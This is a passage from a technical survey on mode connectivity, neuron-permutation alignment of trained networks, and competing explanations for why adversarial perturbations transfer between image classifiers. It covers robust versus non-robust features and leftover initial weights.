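Research since 2018 suggests that trained networks are less varied than their weights make them look. Garipov and colleagues, and separately Draxler and colleagues, found curves through weight space that join independently trained networks with almost no rise in loss, a property called mode connectivity. Finding these curves requires a search that holds the two trained networks fixed and adjusts the path between them until the loss along it is low. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) reviews several proofs that such paths must exist, though often under strong assumptions. One proof requires more neurons in the first hidden layer than there are training examples, which means over 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

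A straight path is a stricter test, since it leaves nothing to adjust. For networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, the loss barrier is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − (λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)) ]

L(θ) is the average loss. At each point along the line, the formula takes the loss of the network with blended weights and subtracts the same blend of the two original losses. B is the largest of these differences. When B is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

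Weight symmetries can create a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. In the two-neuron network f, averaging the weights of the neuron 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) with those of its rescaled copy 0.3 · ReLU(20x − 10) gives 1.65 · ReLU(11x − 5.5), which contributes 27.2 at x = 2 instead of 9. The error grows without limit as the scaling factor c increases. Averaging f with a copy whose neurons have swapped places also changes the function: both neurons become 1.75 · ReLU(0.5x + 1.5), and the output at x = 5 falls from 27 to 14. But raising c gradually from 1 to 10 traces a curve from f to its rescaled copy without changing the function.

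Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most of the barriers seen in practice arise because each training run orders its neurons differently. Their permutation conjecture is that, for sufficiently wide networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches of data), some reordering π of one network's neurons will with high probability make the barrier between θ_A and π(θ_B) small. If this is right, the solutions that training finds lie in one large valley of the loss once their neurons are put in matching order.

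Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents methods for finding such a reordering. Its weight-matching method looks for the ordering that brings the two sets of weights as close together as possible, on the assumption that neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights have similar functions. No known efficient method solves this exactly for all layers at once, so the method reorders one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through the layers repeatedly. After alignment, the barrier between some independently trained image classifiers fell to about zero.

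That success depended on using wide layers. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025), the method needed layers 32 times the normal width in ResNet-20 or four times the normal width in VGG-16, two standard image classifiers, when tested on CIFAR-10. The number of weights between two layers depends on the width of both, so making each layer 32 times wider gives roughly a thousand times as many weights.

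### Extending alignment to transformers

Reordering also proved insufficient for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, attribute this to the additional symmetries that transformers have, and they align networks using four classes of transformation:

- **Permutations** reorder neurons, as before.
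- **Semi-permutations** also allow splitting. An attention head, a component that lets each position in the input draw information from the others, can be divided into two heads with a share of its output each.
- **Orthogonal transformations** rotate or reflect the vector that passes from layer to layer. They preserve the function if the normalisation step depends only on the vector's length, and the usual step can be rewritten in that form.
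- **Invertible maps** apply inside an attention head, where certain pairs of weight matrices matter only through their product. Multiplying one matrix by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse changes nothing.

Their best method, learned matching, starts from the result of weight matching. It then blends the two networks at a random point near the middle of the line between their weights, measures the training loss of the blend, and adjusts the transformation of one network to reduce that loss. The transformation doesn't change the function that network computes, so the method can lower the loss along the path without retraining either network.

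Theus and colleagues tested this on small Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and on two small language models built like GPT-2. All had six layers. The table gives the loss barriers on test data. "Reordering only" means that learned matching could reorder the entries of the vector passed between layers but could not rotate the vector.

| Alignment | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style, BookCorpus |
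|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, all classes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Guessing uniformly among the ten CIFAR-10 classes gives a loss of about 2.3, so a barrier of 1.69 means the blended network has lost most of its ability. The image results are striking because the barrier vanishes at an ordinary width. The language result is weaker. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 0.41 means the worst blend assigns the correct next token about a third less probability, in the geometric mean, than the original models do. Theus and colleagues also found that learned matching hardly changed the orderings it took from weight matching, and that nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to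 the rotation.

### Where alignment fails

Ordinary convolutional networks remain an obstacle. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at several widths and aligned them by weight matching. The barriers stayed large at one and two times the standard width. Narrower networks may reach different solutions, or weight matching may miss a good ordering that exists.

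Reordering neurons cannot always remove a barrier. Zhao and colleagues proved that in a wide class of networks with a rescaling symmetry, the barrier on the straight line between two zero-loss solutions can be arbitrarily large. Under a mild extra condition, this holds even after the best reordering of the last hidden layer. The proof relies on very uneven rescaling, like a huge c in the two-neuron example, and the barrier is bounded for rescaled copies whose weights stay below a fixed size. They suggest that barriers are smaller in practice than the theorem allows because gradient descent reaches only a small part of the solution set.

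The part of the zero-loss set that training reaches depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compared AdamW, a standard optimiser for large networks, with a newer one called Muon. With a penalty on large weights, AdamW in effect limits the size of each weight, while Muon limits how much a whole weight matrix can stretch a vector. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they proved that, for each limit, the zero-loss solutions within it form a single connected set if the layer is wide enough. The width required by their proof for Muon can grow extremely fast with the dimension of the data, so that result has little bearing on networks of normal size. In a small example they constructed, AdamW and Muon reached zero-loss solutions that no path can join without a rise in loss. They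 found low-loss curves between GPT-2 models trained with different optimisers, although the loss rose substantially along the straight line between two such models.

Very wide networks pose the most serious challenge to the idea that independently trained networks reach the same solution with their neurons in different orders. Ito and colleagues averaged the weights of such networks without aligning them first, and the accuracy of the average rose steadily with width. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the normal width, the averaged network was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals, compared with 5.1 points after weight matching. For VGG-11 at 16 times the normal width, accuracy fell by 1.3 points without alignment and 7.0 points after weight matching. Each figure comes from three pairs of networks, and the results vary a good deal, but alignment clearly wasn't needed to keep the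 average accurate. Even randomly reordering the neurons before averaging lowered accuracy only slightly.

This happens because a very wide network uses only a small part of its capacity, and two independent networks tend to use different parts. In a hidden layer of four neurons, for example, network A might use only neurons 1 and 2 and network B only neurons 3 and 4, with all other weights zero. Averaging the weights halves every incoming and outgoing weight, so the output is (f_A(x) + f_B(x))/4. The averaged network contains both originals side by side and outputs the label with the highest combined score. In deeper networks, each additional layer halves the scores again, and Ito and colleagues had to scale them back up before the loss barrier came close to zero.

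They confirmed this account by comparing the averaged network's outputs with the average of the two original networks' outputs. For wide networks, the two were almost proportional. The effect also depended on a fairly strong penalty on large weights, which encourages a network to use few directions in each layer. When they reduced the penalty from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned.

Two networks can therefore be linearly connected because one is a reordered copy of the other, or because both fit into the same wide network without interfering. The loss barrier is near zero either way, but in the second case the networks can compute different functions.

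### Flat paths between different functions

The two-weight classifiers A = (1, 0) and B = (1, 10) show the same thing without any hidden neurons. Every classifier on the line between them has weights (1, w₂), with w₂ between 0 and 10, and gives the same scores on the two training points, so the training loss is constant along the line and the barrier is zero. At the perturbed point (1, −0.2), however, the score is 1 − 0.2w₂, which is negative when w₂ exceeds 5. The perturbation therefore fools every classifier past the midpoint of the line, including B, but does not fool A.

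Loss is also an average over examples, so it can stay level while some predictions become correct and others become wrong. Kiss and colleagues observed this in pairs of aligned ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the normal width. Moving one network's weights a tenth of the way towards the other's raised test accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points on average, but changed the predicted label on about 120 of the 10,000 test images. Of these, roughly 60 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong.

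The networks at the two ends of the path also differ. In the same study, the networks averaged about 94.95% accuracy individually, and combining the scores of two aligned networks raised this to 95.79%. Combining two copies of the same function would not have improved accuracy, so the networks must classify some test images differently. Alignment could not have removed these differences, because it only reorders the neurons.

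A barrier that remains may be more informative than one that disappears. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which language models without a low-loss straight path between them generalised differently. They also cite work in which the lack of such a path indicated that two models based their predictions on different attributes of the input.

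## The view that the data determine the weak points

Independently trained networks can disagree about some images and still share most of their weak points. This would happen if the weak points came from patterns in the training data that every accurate classifier uses. The oldest version of this idea starts from linear classifiers.

### Different runs, one linear classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial perturbations to tiny effects that add up, and saw the near-linearity of neural networks as a side effect of making them easy to train. A ReLU, for example, is exactly linear wherever its input is positive. Developers who use S-shaped functions tune them to stay mostly in their straight middle part.

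In a nearly linear network, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact image. A perturbation raises the loss if it points even partly along the gradient, and it flips the label if it is large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues varied the size of a sign-gradient perturbation to an image of a handwritten 4. The network's ten scores changed almost linearly with that size, and the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range. If weak points fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets, a perturbation made for one network has a fair chance of fooling another.

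Broad regions don't explain why different networks often give a perturbed image the same wrong label. To explain this, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different subsets of the data, so the direction of perturbation that harms it most hardly changes.

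To test whether linearity explains why different models make the same mistakes, Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed images of digits to fool a deep network, then showed them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain fixed points. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would produce about 11% agreement. The difference between the two models supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is a lot of agreement for a model that isn't built to be linear. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity doesn't account for every shared mistake.

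They also trained twelve networks with different random seeds and combined their outputs. If each run had its own weak points, the combination should have been much harder to fool. Its error rate was 91.1% on perturbations aimed at all twelve networks and 87.9% on perturbations aimed at only one. This is strong evidence that the seed made little difference. However, the perturbations could change each pixel by up to 0.25, about eight times the limit now usual for CIFAR-10.

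Under the linear explanation, the weak points depend on the type of model as well as the data. The explanation also doesn't show why the data determine such a fragile classifier.

### Weak cues that add up

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) filled this gap with a simple invented data set. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d inputs each come from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

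Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, while one that uses a single weak input is right only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak inputs has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label in 99.9% of cases. A classifier with the best possible accuracy must therefore rely heavily on the weak inputs.

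An attacker who may change every input by 2η, here 0.06, can move the mean of each weak input from ηy to −ηy. The sign of their average is now wrong in 99.9% of cases. The change is tiny compared with the ordinary spread of each weak input, and it barely affects x₁. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for any L∞ budget of at least 2η, every classifier obeys

standard accuracy ≥ 1 − δ implies robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

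With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The bound holds because an attacked input looks like an ordinary input of the other class. The shift gives the weak inputs exactly the distribution they have in class −y. In the 95% of cases where x₁ equals y, the attacked input therefore looks like an ordinary example of class −y whose x₁ is wrong. Such examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with overall error δ can misclassify at most a share δ/0.05 of them. It labels the rest −y, which is wrong for the attacked input. The classifier is thus right on at most 0.95 × δ/0.05 = 19δ of the attacked inputs, and counting the remaining 5% of cases doesn't raise the bound.

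In this proof, the weak points depend only on the data distribution, not on the architecture, the random seed or the number of training examples. The attacker shifts the inputs in the same way whatever the classifier, and any sufficiently accurate classifier fails on them. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that adversarial perturbations may transfer between real networks for a similar reason.

In this setting, making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy. Adversarial training makes a linear classifier ignore the weak inputs, which leaves both its standard and its robust accuracy at 95%. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy on real images when they used the full training set. With few training examples, adversarial training instead improved accuracy on ordinary test images, most clearly for MNIST. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers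 and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones. By one of its fitted formulas, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% reduces the perturbation needed by about two-thirds. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) extends the argument from small perturbations to changes of environment, where a classifier loses accuracy because it relied on correlations specific to its training data.

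The theorem's relevance to photographs depends on p. If the robust input were always right, p would be 1 and the bound would disappear. People recognise most photographs despite small perturbations, so good robust cues exist. The trade-off may therefore not be inherent in the task, but Tsipras and colleagues point out that a network might rely on the weak cues anyway.

### Robust and non-robust features

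Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that real photographs contain cues like these. They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature, and rescale it to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels y of +1 and −1, with E standing for the average over the data distribution, they define three kinds:

- A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.
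- It is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ > 0, if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where the minimum runs over all changes δ within the budget.
- It is **useful but non-robust** if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

In the example with 10,000 weak inputs, the attack changes the usefulness of their rescaled average from 0.95 to −0.95, so the average is useful but non-robust. The usefulness of x₁ only falls from 0.90 to 0.84, so x₁ is robustly useful. An ordinary loss function depends only on how well a feature predicts the label, so training uses both features.

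Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. To build a "robust" version of the CIFAR-10 training set, they took these steps:

1. Train a network adversarially, and let g(x) be the output of its second-to-last layer for an image x.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the pixels of the starting image by gradient descent until its g is as close as possible to g(x).
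4. Store the result with the label y.

The new image has the features that the robust network uses for x. Any other features come from the randomly chosen image and have no relation to y. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images, with and without perturbations in the L2 norm.

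| Training set and method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control set, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images made ordinary training produce a fairly robust network. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is partly a property of the data set. The images in the control data set mostly still look like the random pictures they started from, so most of the labels look wrong to a person. Yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

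### Learning from labels that look wrong

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested directly whether adversarial perturbations contain useful information. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and used PGD to perturb every training image towards a wrong class t, limiting the L2 norm of each perturbation to 0.5 (about 2.3/255 per colour value if spread evenly). They then labelled each perturbed image t, trained a new network from scratch on these images, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

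They chose t either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that every dog was labeled "frog" and every frog "horse". The second version is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible content would call a dog in the test set a frog. To answer "dog", a network must have learned to recognize dogs from perturbed pictures of deer, the class before dogs in the list.

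| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on a balanced test with nine classes. Since the new network performed far above this on images that neither network had seen, the perturbations must have contained patterns that go with the correct label in general. The result counts against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that adversarial perturbations come from overfitting, at least as a complete explanation, because peculiarities of one training sample wouldn't help with new images.

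The account also predicts that perturbations will transfer between networks. If non-robust features belong to the data distribution, networks trained on independent samples should learn similar ones, and a perturbation that reverses such a feature should work on all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested a more specific consequence. They perturbed images against one network, a ResNet-50, labelled each image with the class after its own, and trained five other architectures on the result. When the same architectures were trained on ordinary data, the ResNet-50's perturbations more often fooled those that had learned more from the altered set. Five architectures is a small sample, but this pattern would not be expected if the weak points came only from chance details of training.

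### When the data fix the fragile direction

In the two-weight example, the data left w₂ free and the random seed set its value. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a model in which the data fix the corresponding weight. The two classes are normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier is

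label = sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, each weight is the class mean divided by the variance. Suppose the first coordinate has mean ±2 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Both coordinates separate the classes equally well, but their weights are 2/1 = 2 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. These weights have the same direction as those of the fragile classifier B, (1, 10). In this example, every training run with enough data reaches that direction, whatever the seed.

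The classifier is right 99.8% of the time, compared with 97.7% for one that uses only the first coordinate. But the centre of each class is 0.40 from the classifier's boundary, compared with 2 for the simpler classifier. The data vary little along the second coordinate, so a small change along it is large compared with the differences between examples in that coordinate.

Ilyas and colleagues proved a formula for the resulting damage. If an attacker pays a penalty of strength C for the length of the change, a direction with variance s adds

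(Cs / (Cs − 1))² − 1

to the loss. With C = 200, the wide direction adds 0.01 and the narrow one adds 3. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions.

Adversarial training leaves the means alone and, for small budgets, replaces each variance s by

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ becomes smaller as the budget grows. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weights change from (2, 20) to about (1.7, 1.5). The distance from the class centre to the boundary rises from 0.40 to 1.64, and accuracy falls from 99.8% to 98.5%. Ilyas and colleagues interpret adversarial training as adding a human assumption about which changes are small, since nothing in the data singles out ordinary length as the right measure. They also describe similar data on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training doesn't find it.

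### Copied networks and leaked cues

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published other researchers' comments on the paper, some with new experiments. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) examined whether visible features could explain the results. When the labels are random, no visible feature predicts them, so pushing a robust feature even slightly towards the target class creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label images, using only ten features that he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% on the ordinary test set, so visible features explain some of the random-label result. When trained on the next-class images, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so this test gives no reason to attribute the 43.7% result to visible features.

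The definition of a non-robust feature has a more basic problem, shown in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019). Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that counts as useful but non-robust. Classifier B's score, x₁ + 10x₂, is such a mixture if x₂ is faint noise that contains no information about the label.

In his analysis of truck and frog pictures, Goh also found no single direction that was both clearly useful and fragile. He had to add up many weak directions to make one, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

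Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, conceded that their definition allows features that mix a useful part with a useless one, but argued that their experiment rules them out. If the perturbations had changed only the useless part, the useful part would have been paired with the wrong label in the next-class set, and the new network would have failed on ordinary images. Their experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than their definition states.

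Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network was simply copying the old one, because a trained network had chosen the labels. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. He then kept only the 18,768 images it had labelled wrongly, without perturbing any of them. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothes as digits, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels correctly classified 91.04% of real digits.

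Wallace's experiments show that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues replied that a network trained on another's errors can copy useful features only if those errors contain them. This seems right for the CIFAR-10 results, since what the new network copied helped it classify unseen photographs. But copying can also work when there is nothing general to learn. Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, trained a small network on them, and trained a second on adversarially perturbed versions of the points with the resulting wrong labels. The second network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly, although no rule connected the points to their labels. The accuracy on new images therefore supports Ilyas and colleagues' view, but the copying alone does not.

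### Perturbations that carry no feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found adversarial perturbations that belong to a single network. He trained one network f to attack and ten more that differed from it in their random starting weights. His attack looked for a perturbed image x that minimises

L(f, x, target label) + average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

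A low value means that f gives the target label while the other ten still give the correct one. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a new network that was not used in the search. He also repeated the experiment with next-class labels and tested the resulting classifier on ordinary images, once with the correct labels and once with every label shifted to the next class.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools f | Fools a new network | Trained classifier, correct labels | Trained classifier, shifted labels |
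|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The PGD rows replicate the original finding, though with lower accuracy and larger budgets than Ilyas and colleagues reported. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled f almost every time but hardly ever transferred, and a new classifier trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from the perturbations. It learned from the visible content instead and labelled dogs as frogs.

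Nakkiran also constructed data with no fragile cues. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell the two kinds apart under L∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. The network changed its answer on almost every test image after an L∞ change of 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the weakness came from overfitting.

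Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fixing faults in the network won't remove the vulnerability as long as useful non-robust features exist. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations come from useful features, or that the data set is the only cause. They also saw support for their account in Nakkiran's results, because the perturbations that failed to transfer between networks were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing useful.

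Both sides are right about their own perturbations, but the strict version of the view, that the data determine all of a network's weak points, is wrong. Nearly every image has a weak point that belongs to one network alone, within the same size limit as the shared ones. However, avoiding the weak points of ten networks was enough to avoid those of an eleventh, so the shared weak points must be very similar from seed to seed. Ordinary PGD is not designed to avoid the shared weak points, which helps explain why its perturbations transfer much more often.

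### Other training objectives

All of these experiments used networks trained to predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They built robust and non-robust data sets by matching a trained classifier's internal features, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained networks on them with three objectives that need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise when two altered images come from the same picture, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove noise. Li and colleagues then used the labels to fit a linear classifier to each network's internal features, and measured its accuracy as a share of what the same method achieves with the original images.

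For contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the share was 0.791 with the robust set and 0.433 with the non-robust set. The gap was much wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes:

| Training objective, Tiny-ImageNet | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion model | 0.861 | 0.141 |

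Perturbations also transferred well between three architectures trained to predict labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

That conclusion may go too far. In the non-robust set, the visible content of a picture comes mostly from an unrelated image, and only a faint pattern corresponds to the label. A network that never sees the labels has no particular reason to pick out that pattern over the visible content, so a low score doesn't mean the pattern is useless for predicting labels, which is how Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness. The experiments do show that images alone don't determine the weak points. The labels and the training objective matter too, and networks that differ only in random seed share both.

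Li and colleagues also retested the claim that ordinary training on a robust data set produces robust networks. Against AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on a set built from an L2-robust network kept 18.93% accuracy, close to the 21.85% in the original paper. Accuracy was lower under the L∞ norm with a budget of 4/255, at 12.37% in one test of a network trained to predict labels and 0.23% under the least favourable of the four objectives. Li and colleagues report that Tsilivis and colleagues (2022) had already found little L∞ robustness from such data, but without the usual random flips and crops of the training images, which can make a large difference. The robust set is therefore weaker evidence that vulnerability comes from the data than the original results suggested. The mislabelled images remain the better evidence, though Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial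 Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute even the result from those images to the way networks store features.

### Real patterns or artefacts of processing

Even if non-robust features predict labels on new photographs, they could still be products of the way networks process images. The philosopher Cameron Buckner raised this possibility in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning. He accepts that the features are predictive and do not merely reflect overfitting to one training set. People may miss them because human eyes are less acute, or because the human mind cannot grasp fine patterns spread over a whole picture. He also cites an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images, and did so at rates well above chance for most of the images tested.

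An artefact can be predictive. For example, the supports inside a telescope often produce spikes of light around bright stars in its pictures. These spikes reliably indicate a bright star, and anyone with a similar telescope sees them, even though they are not part of the star.

Non-robust features could be patterns in the photographs or stable artefacts of how networks process them. High test accuracy is consistent with both, because a stable artefact would also predict the label on new images. Transfer between networks with different seeds is also consistent with both, because those networks process images in the same way. Tests across architectures and training objectives are more informative, but their results are mixed. Non-robust features transfer between several architectures, which suggests that they are patterns in the photographs, but they largely fail to transfer between training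 objectives, which suggests that they depend on the processing. The architectures tested were mostly convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, so even the transfer between architectures could come partly from a shared design.

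## The view that the training run determines the weak points

Some weak points reflect patterns in the data, but a network may be able to fit the data without them. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training on the same images produced a far more robust network, but its accuracy was about four percentage points lower.

Training may select a fragile network even when a robust one would fit the data equally well. To prove this, one would have to show that such a robust network exists and explain why gradient descent doesn't find it. Researchers have proved both for some simple kinds of data.

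### Weights that training never changes

In the two-weight example, x₂ is zero at both training points, so w₂ keeps its random starting value. A large starting value makes the classifier fragile. If x₂ were typically 0.01 in size, training would correct w₂, but roughly 10,000 times more slowly than w₁, because the gradient for w₂ and the effect of a given change in w₂ on the score would both be a hundred times smaller.

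The effect also occurs in models other than classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to early case counts. The model has two parameters, a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D, but early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2. The share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. The fitting procedure can return either pair, depending on where it starts.

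Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that leftover weights make a neural network fragile. Their network has d inputs and m hidden neurons:

N(x) = u₁ · ReLU(w₁·x) + … + u_m · ReLU(w_m·x)

Each weight vector wᵢ starts with random entries of variance 1/d, and each uᵢ stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. All the data lie in a subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions, so they never vary in the other ℓ directions. The gradient for wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it also lies in P. Training therefore changes only the part of wᵢ inside P, and the remaining part, ŵᵢ, keeps its starting value.

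These leftover parts have no effect on any input inside P, so neither the training loss nor an ordinary test can detect them. They matter as soon as an input leaves P. If k neurons are active at an input x₀, the gradient of the output in the unused directions is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over those k neurons. Each ŵᵢ has a squared length of about ℓ/d. The vectors are random and independent, so their squared lengths roughly add up, to (k/m) × (ℓ/d). Melamed and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the length of this gradient is at least

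√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the neurons active and half the directions unused, that is 0.35 for any number of inputs. But the length of the input grows like √d if each value is about 1 in size. In high dimensions, a step that is short compared with the input can therefore change the output substantially.

A steep gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that the label will flip, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation z. It is a signed sum of all the leftover parts, and its direction is the same for every input. It flips the label with high probability, and its length is at most

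8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons that push against the current label.

This guarantee is useful only in very high dimensions. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), so a network that takes the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image can have at most eight hidden neurons. If two of the eight count towards k′, the bound is over 45 times the network's output. For any output above about 1.2, the bound exceeds the length of the image vector. Melamed and colleagues attribute the limit on the number of neurons to their proof technique.

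Real images come fairly close to meeting the assumption about the data. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance, and 216 account for 95%. The other directions still contain some variance, so the weights along them receive some training.

### Shrinking the leftover weights

Leftover weights do not contribute to the fit, so shrinking them does not reduce accuracy. One way to shrink them is to start training with smaller weights. If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the gradient in the unused directions is at most β√(2kℓ/m). The usual choice is β = 1/√d. With β = 1/(d√2), the gradient is at most 1/√d, and changing an output of ordinary size takes a perturbation about as long as the input. For CIFAR-10 images, these starting weights are 78 times smaller than usual.

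L2 regularisation, a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² on the weights, has the same effect gradually. Each training step with step size η multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, reducing them 78-fold takes about 87,000 steps, or more than 220 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set in batches of 128. A shorter run leaves some of the random initialisation in place.

Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network with ever smaller starting weights in its first layer, on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions and on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space. They then attacked 200 points with PGD. Smaller starting weights moved the decision boundary further away in the directions in which the data do not vary, and an unrestricted attack also needed a larger perturbation. But smaller weights made almost no difference to attacks confined to the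 directions in which the data vary, so the network must also have weak points that do not come from leftover starting weights.

### Equal error, different weak directions

Untrained weights also explain the result of D'Amour and colleagues in which a small shift tripled one network's error and hardly affected another's. Their random-feature model leaves the whole first layer at its random start and predicts a number instead of a label:

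f(x) = θ · ReLU(Wx)

Each of the N rows of W is a random vector of length 1, and training adjusts only θ. The inputs have length √d, and the correct answer is a linear function of them. Once there are at least as many neurons as training examples, some θ fits the examples exactly, and when there are more neurons than examples, infinitely many do. Gradient descent starting from θ = 0 finds the shortest one.

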